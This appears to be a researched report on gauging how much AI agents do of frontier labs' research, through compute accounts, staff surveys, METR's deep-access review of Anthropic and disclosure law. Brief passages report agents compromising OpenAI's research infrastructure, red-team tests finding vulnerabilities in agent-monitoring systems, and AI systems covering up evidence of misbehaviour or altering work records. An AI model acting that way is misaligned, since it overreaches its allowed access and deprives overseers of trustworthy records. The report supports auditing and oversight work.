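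Money seems a more natural common unit. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day, or about $1 million a year, AI accounts for 13% of the combined cost of researcher and agents for the median researcher and 64% at the 90th percentile.

The two figures give a minimum for the whole research organisation's share, though neither is that share itself. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 and the next 40% use at least $600, the average per researcher is at least $940 even if everyone else uses nothing. AI then accounts for at least 19% of the combined cost, or at least 32% if the salary cost is $2,000 a day.

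All these shares depend on the price of inference. OpenAI valued its agents' work at the prices it charges customers, which may be far above its own costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its customers. If OpenAI's costs were also 15% of its prices, the median researcher's agents would cost about $90 a day and account for 2% of the combined cost.

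Spending can also jump because staff switch to a different model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noticed that the median in OpenAI's chart stayed at around $150 to $165 a day into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that researchers had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the increase may partly reflect a higher price per token and partly reflect work that researchers could not delegate before.

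Even these large sums could be hard to find in a developer's overall accounts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,000 of inference a day, their agents would account for about 1.5% of that. If the agents did twice as much research, the added spending would still be smaller than the ordinary month-to-month variation in spending on training runs.

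### How computing moved when OpenAI restricted Astra

Detailed accounts can show where computing power goes when a developer restricts one use of it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, fell sharply. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that the model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and required researchers to run it only in more secure environments.

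In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the decline. Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing in the workloads that OpenAI analysed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
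| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

An outsider who saw only the total would have noticed a fall of about 2%, but with the breakdown by model they could have seen that most of the computing had moved elsewhere. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that researchers described finding other uses for the computing. It expects computing power to move to other uses whenever new controls restrict it.

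If a pause stopped work only on a developer's most capable model, the developer could use the same chips to improve a smaller model or run more agents. Accounts that list computing by model and activity would show this switch, but not how much progress the new work produced. An hour of computing on a weaker model could be nearly as useful to the research as an hour on the most capable one, or almost useless.

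The accounts would also have to cover all of a developer's computing. OpenAI's figures include only the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, so computing that moved to early training or to customers would not appear. Readers also cannot tell from a category why people ran the work in it. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning was meant to test safety and security improvements, although it used the same chips and model as research on capabilities.

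### Who could check the accounts from outside?

Compute accounting is a method from research on verifying AI treaties. An inspector measures how much computing power a developer used and checks that the developer's declared uses explain nearly all of it, ideally 100% (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above some size, by verifying all its workloads and showing that they added up to its data centres' full capacity. In principle, the developer could show in the same way that it had no undeclared agents.

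The match would have to be very close. If a developer with a $50 billion computing budget accounted for 95% of it, the remaining $2.5 billion would be enough to pay for more than three times the agent use in the example of 1,000 researchers.

Cloud providers could help establish the total, because they bill developers for rented computing power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers and omit developers' own hardware. Anthropic has deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several others, so an auditor would need records from all of them. The providers also have a stake in the outcome. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. An investor could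 lose money if Anthropic had to pause, while a competitor might benefit.

Chip records offer a rough independent check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, not how much they own. Epoch AI's first guess is that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab each use about half of their parent company's computing power. Estimates like these might reveal that a developer had left a large data centre out of its accounts, but they are much too coarse to reveal a change in its use of AI agents.

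Power use is harder to hide than an accounting entry, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look much like AI training on a power meter. Software can classify workloads more precisely when the developer cooperates. These classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against a developer that disguises its work.

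Telling training from inference is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the precision of the numbers a chip uses is not a reliable clue, because some large training runs use low precision too. A better clue is whether the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, keep changing in the chip's memory. The report rates this method as moderately feasible and estimates that it could be ready in less than three years. Even a perfect test would not show whether a model was helping a researcher or a paying customer, since both uses are inference. An auditor would need the developer's account records to tell them apart.

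Special hardware could make the developer's declarations more trustworthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips with built-in activity meters, and methods for proving facts about a workload without revealing its code or data. An inspector could also rerun part of a declared workload and compare the results. Inspectors could use these checks to confirm that a training run happened as declared, but not to determine whether a person or an AI agent designed it.

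Financial auditors already have a reason to check how companies divide costs between serving customers and research, because the division affects the profit margin that investors see. They have much less reason to check whether research computing went to training or to internal agents, because that split doesn't change total research spending. A regulator would have to require that check separately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's review of a filing is no substitute. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the commission has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

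### Upper limits on the AI share

Verified accounts could still put an upper limit on how much research AI agents did. Suppose 1,000 researchers work a total of 8,000 hours a day, running an agent costs $20 an hour, and the accounts show that the developer spent no more than $40,000 a day on internal agents. The agents then worked at most 2,000 hours a day, or 20% of the combined total. AI's share of the work would be below a 50% threshold unless an agent hour was worth at least four human hours.

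If the agents cost $1 million a day, they could have worked 50,000 hours. AI's share would be 86% if their hours were worth as much as people's and 38% if they were worth a tenth as much, so the accounts could not show whether the developer had crossed the threshold. Low spending on agents can therefore help show that AI did not do most of the research, but high spending alone can't show that it did. The limit also becomes less useful as agents get cheaper, because the same $40,000 would buy twice as many hours at $10 an hour. The auditor would have to count any unexplained computing and any agents the developer rented from another company.

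Within that limit, the accounts can't show who deserves credit for the research. For the project in the previous section that began over lunch, they would list twelve runs and a small charge for the agent. They would not show who chose the idea, and the runs would have cost the same if the researcher had thought of everything herself.

Much of a developer's research computing may go to work other than training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. Chan and colleagues suggest software that would label each job on a developer's computers by its purpose. If a shared ID number linked those labels to the agent transcripts, an auditor could also see which jobs an agent launched. But if a researcher settled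 on the idea for an experiment away from the computer, the auditor could learn that only by asking her.

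## What can staff interviews and surveys show?

The researcher whose project began over lunch could say whether she already had the idea when she opened the agent, and her colleague could say whether he remembered it the same way. She could also say how much of the agent's work she ignored before settling on run 7. Staff know about work that the records omit, such as a project that moved to a contractor or an experiment run with an unlogged tool. They can also say what they would have done without AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

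Most surveys of AI researchers have asked about something else, which is how much faster or more productive people feel when they use AI.

### How much faster staff say they are

In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work and it made them 50% more productive. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. They typically answered that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

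The October figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae (2026), METR's reasons included that people answered with little effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a faster company. Slack also shows who left each reaction, so colleagues could see one another's votes. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 people provided little evidence about risk.

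A more careful survey, which METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026, produced lower numbers. METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with AI to them, their team or their managers (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

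METR gives an example of how a speed-up measured by time can differ from the benefit to research. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by time, the week's speed-up is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30), or 3.9 times, even if the website hardly matters to the research.

METR also examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its value questions. It could see public output from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the organisation's earlier research on overestimates. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

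| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its engineers and researchers | Productivity | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR, February to April 2026 | The same people | Speed | 3 times |
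| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff who voted on Slack | Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

### What would a fourfold gain mean?

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues against taking the March figure at face value. On a strict reading, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times. A respondent might instead have meant that this week's tasks would take four times as long without AI, or that AI was worth as much as quadrupling the staff. Both are weaker claims, because people do different tasks when they have AI and a larger staff has to coordinate. Redwood Research also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question or how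 long people spent answering it. Anthropic gave more detail in a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

Redwood Research also estimated how a gain in labour would affect the pace of research:

*research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing for experiments)^0.45*

If computing stays the same, a fourfold gain in labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Its own guess of a 1.55-fold gain in labour would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood doubted that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.75 times, and it believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the labour gain closer to 1.5 times than 4.

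By contrast, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of each researcher at Anthropic. He applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. But he assumed that a line of code was as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with him.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is harder for the sceptics to explain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under Redwood Research's formula, a doubling requires a labour gain of about 5.3 times. That suggests the sceptics were too cautious, at least about the newer models, although something other than AI may have caused part of the doubling.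 A labour gain of 12 times still looks too high, because under the formula it would nearly triple progress. However, the formula's exponents are guesses, and METR's baseline was an earlier period when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI.

Anthropic had also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research puts the figure at about 5 times. Even with a perfectly accurate survey, Anthropic and Redwood would therefore disagree about whether a developer had crossed a threshold set on the speed-up in overall progress.

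### METR's trial and its follow-up

In early 2025 METR compared how much developers thought AI sped up their work with how long the work took. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the method. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

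The slowdown finding is out of date, because newer tools have long overtaken the ones studied, and it applied to people working on code they already knew well. The more lasting result is that people who had just finished the work misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. They may have become better judges since then, but METR's follow-up couldn't determine whether they have.

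METR (2026) began the follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero (38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones).

METR calls these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

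A developer can hide most of the time AI saves by withholding the few tasks where it saves the most. Suppose a developer has ten small tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 with AI, and two large ones that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. Across all twelve tasks, AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 22, or by 63%. If the developer submits only the small tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

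Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. These problems would probably be worse if an AI developer repeated the trial, since its researchers rely on agents even more.

### Why a speed-up doesn't give an AI share

Suppose a researcher truthfully says that AI makes her four times as fast. On work that would take her 40 hours without AI, it might lead 30 hours' worth of tasks and finish them almost instantly, while she does the rest by hand. Or it might help with every task, cutting the time each takes to a quarter, while she makes all the decisions. She finishes in 10 hours either way, but AI's share at level 4 is 75% in the first case and zero in the second.

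Surveys of staff's AI use don't show how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work in 2025, but that could include anything from a quick question to a finished experiment. Redwood Research also considers it hard to convert a share of work into an estimate of how much AI speeds work up. If a pause threshold depends on the share of research done by AI, interviewers have to ask which work staff did and which work AI did.

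### Why staff might give a misleading answer

Employees often own shares in their company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public that month. A story about rapid automation might raise the share price, but a pause would probably lower it. Someone with $3 million in shares would lose $300,000 if the price fell by a tenth. An employee might therefore overstate AI's role in a voluntary survey but understate it if a binding threshold applied.

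Enthusiasm can also raise staff estimates. Staff who have just received a new model may think first of the tasks it speeds up most, and people who build AI may want to believe that it works. Fear of reprisal would matter more once the reported share of research done by AI had consequences. If only four people knew that a manager had relabelled a project, the company could easily guess which of them had told the auditor.

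If managers choose who is interviewed, they could leave out everyone who would mention hidden work. METR's review of Anthropic included about 15 interviews with key staff. Interviewing key staff suits questions that need expert knowledge, but an auditor looking for hidden work would do better to choose interviewees at random. If 20% of staff know about such work and would mention it, 15 random interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% do, the chance is 54%, and the auditor would need about 45 interviews to raise it to 90%.

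### Better ways to ask

An auditor could start by asking staff about specific pieces of work, which would tell her more than asking how much AI helps them. She might sample 50 changes that the company merged in the past two weeks and ask the people involved where each idea came from, what the AI agent produced and what they threw away. For one change, she might ask who suggested dropping examples the model had already mastered. She could also interview two people separately about the same change to see how far their memories agree, then compare their answers with the agent's transcript.

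Time diaries would help measure human work that leaves no record. Researchers might note what they and their agents were doing at a few random moments each day. This could account for many of the unrecorded hours, which make AI's share look too large when they are left out. METR is optimistic that time-use studies combined with careful questions could be useful, but people running several agents at once may still struggle to say which task they were working on.

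The auditor could check diaries against transcripts. METR (2026) used its own staff's transcripts to estimate how long they worked with AI, adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. If someone recorded four hours with agents in a diary but the transcripts contained only six such windows, or one hour, the auditor could ask about the difference. The person might have spent that time reading the agents' results.

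Experts disagree about whom to ask. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they might give more grounded answers about the company's overall gain. Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand the definitions in detail, even if they aren't a representative sample. The people who did the work are a better choice than either group for estimating the share of research done by AI, since a manager may not know whose idea an experiment was and may have more to lose from a high figure.

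Taking AI tools away from some staff for a while would test what they say they would lose without them. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI tools for that month. METR suggests making such questions more realistic by taking the tools away from some respondents. If a developer with 1,000 researchers did this to 50 of them for two weeks, and their output halved, it would lose about 2.5% of its research output over that period. The developer could tolerate that loss, but the 50 might postpone the tasks they wanted AI to do, so the auditor would have to fix staff's task lists before drawing the names. The experiment would still measure only how much AI speeds up work, though diaries from those weeks could also show which kinds of work people stopped doing.

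### Protection for whistleblowers

Some information will reach an auditor only if an employee volunteers it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and requires the large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

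An engineer who noticed that her team was recording AI-led tasks as human work would probably fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law covers her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law, but that may not help if the company's favourable way of counting is lawful. Both laws also specify who can receive a report, such as a government agency or a manager with authority to act, and neither includes private auditors.

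If a developer's shares are publicly traded, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. This could cover someone who reported that the company had given investors a false figure for the share of its AI research done by AI. The European Union's whistleblower rules protect contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and the AI Act extends those rules to reports of breaches of that act. They would cover a report of an inaccurate figure only if the inaccuracy breached the act.

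A law that set a pause threshold could close much of this gap by protecting anyone who spoke to the appointed auditor about how the developer calculated its share, even if the developer had broken no rule.

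## What did outside reviewers find when they were let in?

METR has examined Anthropic's private evidence on automated research twice. In spring 2026, it reviewed part of a risk report, along with some internal documents, to assess whether AI could replace a researcher. Between August and October, it carried out a deep-access review of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, for which the company gave it a large amount of unpublished data and let it interview staff.

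### The survey of 16 employees

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its main reason was that the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, known internally as an "L4". Anthropic could no longer establish this with its standard tests, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

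METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey could not support the conclusion. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered someone who put the chance at 1% as well as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the risk could have been close to 50%.

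Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than below 50%, and Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was therefore 15 answers below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

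METR worried that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could push them to give answers that implied less, because employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording could have had a similar effect. The title included ASL-4, a stricter safety level in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the first line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

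A better survey would not have fixed the argument, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that it would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see the evidence.

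METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but wasn't enough by itself. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

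A reviewer could not reach a conclusion this way about a model that a developer uses only internally. Nobody outside the company would have months of experience with it, so the reviewer would depend much more on the company's own evidence.

METR published two versions of the review on 8 May. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and drops two objections. One was that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The other was that the risk report slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest", when the survey question was only about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software. Both versions contain the same criticisms of the survey's size, answer options and framing.

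The terms of this review allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or stop METR from publishing altogether, but it did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer an answer such as "below 1%", and report other evidence, including how efficiently its training methods used computing power and how much it spent on research inputs. METR saw data of this kind a few months later.

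### Eleven weeks of access

The deep-access review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR's *Featured Research* says that other developers, including OpenAI and xAI, have also given it access and tokens. A reviewer that needs a developer's cooperation for its next project has some reason to stay on good terms, though METR's blunt criticism in May suggests this did not stop it from objecting.

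Anthropic redacted METR's detailed description of the data, but the public report contains a summary, which thezvi quotes. The table lists the main items and how each could help explain Anthropic's pace.

| What Anthropic provided | What it could help METR judge |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the cost of running agents on them | How fast the models were improving |
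| Past figures for the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing | Whether better methods explained the improvement |
| Computing power used for training, by area | Whether larger training runs explained it |
| Headcount, and records linking progress to particular staff | Whether more or better researchers explained it |
| Counts of code changes, spending on agents and staff surveys | How heavily researchers used AI and how much they thought it helped |
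| Internal documents on autonomous research | Whether AI had made any contributions on its own |

METR's interviews with key staff, about 15 in all, covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few other cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers worked especially closely with METR, which believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. This kind of help probably let METR cover far more in eleven weeks than it could have alone.

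### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in METR's analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at the low end Anthropic would hardly have accelerated. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR suggested that this might differ from the estimate for Anthropic alone because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers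 do.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR based this judgement partly on evidence it could not publish. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text, describes how the team reached it. A marked acceleration had seemed surprising to them because research gets harder and depends on growth in computing power. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in it, although they still disagreed among themselves.

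METR lists several reasons why the estimate might be wrong. It could be too high for two main reasons:

- The index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and progress on vaguer work may be slower.
- Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. In the example above, if a normal rate had been 13 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 would be an acceleration of only about 1.5 times.

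It could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average since October 2025 gives those months little weight. METR adds that AI may speed up the research again by automating more of it, and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that Anthropic was not simply expanding its training runs faster than before. It guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, taking away AI's 80% of the increase would leave it about 1.2 times as fast. But METR calls the 80% very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and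 some of its evidence for AI's role comes from staff interviews and surveys, including the weak Slack polls.

### Unreleased models and the system cards

Anthropic had already published estimates of its own acceleration in the system cards for two recent models. METR's figure was higher than either.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
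| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from the benchmark index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

According to Infobae, METR says its estimate differs from the Haiku card's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. If progress is speeding up, adding the latest models will raise the estimate because it gives more weight to the fastest months.

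The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic hid anything in its system cards. Both figures are also well inside METR's confidence interval and consistent with "at least 1.5".

Public evidence leaves out unreleased models, which limits what outsiders can conclude from it. In thezvi's reading, the internal models' scores make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that. Anyone who tracks acceleration through public releases will probably notice it months after the developer could have.

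### Did METR check the 26%?

METR measured speed, so its main findings don't test Anthropic's 26% figure. In its summary of the data it received, METR does not mention the task ratings behind that figure.

Some of what METR heard is broadly consistent with Anthropic's ratings, which put none of the work at the autonomous level. People at Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting staff, and KSL quotes METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. However, both the ratings and what METR heard came from Anthropic.

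The code counts, agent spending and internal documents that METR received would have helped it check the share of research tasks done by AI. But METR was trying to find out whether AI was making progress dangerously fast, and that share would have been indirect evidence.

Reviewers from another organisation saw the scores of unreleased models and the figures for training compute, which outsiders could not have learned otherwise. They concluded that faster growth in compute could not explain the trend. That conclusion depends on Anthropic having supplied accurate and reasonably complete data.

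### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Alongside the main report, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about research automation in its August 2026 Risk Report. METR read both the public version and a longer private one. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The two versions differed mostly in how much certainty they expressed. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was also just below two, and that Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's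 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it "plausible" that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. This was her own interpretation, and METR's companion review is more cautious and concerns the models of mid-July. If the threshold is a doubling, as the wording of the August report suggests, the benchmark evidence can't show whether it has been crossed, because the estimate is 1.9 and its interval,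 from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of 2.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy, did not say in his response to METR whether the company had crossed the threshold. He said the company's forthcoming report on its own speed would explain where it stood relative to the threshold.

### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that there were redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and state its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

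In its analysis of possible bottlenecks, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends heavily on these bottlenecks. METR admits that its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detail, and that it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell what changed METR's mind or whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

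METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. It says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important.

McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially valuable and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

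The argument is serious when applied to technical details, since a description of a more efficient training method could help rivals even if its author meant it as a warning. It is harder to judge whether the argument justifies every redaction, because METR could not describe some of them clearly without revealing what it had agreed to remove. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

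Secrets can also leak from the reviewer. According to METR, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask about such incidents before sharing its most valuable research.

Besides publication, another way to check a reviewer is to have a second team with the same access analyse the redacted evidence without knowing METR's answer. The two teams could then publish whether they agreed. Government officials could also read the full version in confidence. The blog thezvi says the US Congress should see it and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

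### Evaluators who stay

A review that ends in October can't cover what a company does in December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading developers in his September essay on pacing AI development, and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with access like that of employees.

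McCandlish used METR's deep-access review, which Anthropic had arranged earlier in the year, to illustrate why embedded evaluators are a good idea, since reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

METR has also made shorter visits to test whether developers would notice misbehaviour by their AI agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had run a similar test at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. That month METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. If agents can alter or avoid the records of their work, an evaluator who relies on those records could misjudge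 AI's share of the research even when the company is honest.

An evaluator who stayed at a developer for a year could test the records repeatedly and see whether staff changed how they classified work as the developer neared a threshold. The public would benefit less if the developer could redact most of what the evaluator found. An agreement could reduce that problem by naming a few results the evaluator may always publish, such as its own estimate of the share of research done by AI, the margin of error and any change in how that share is defined.

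## What must developers disclose about internal AI use, and what more has been proposed?

Such an agreement would be voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have rules that partly cover how developers use their own models internally, but none requires a developer to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. The rules concern dangers such as a model escaping control, and most of what developers must report about internal use goes to officials in confidence.

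### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which contains the whistleblower protections described earlier, places its main duties on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

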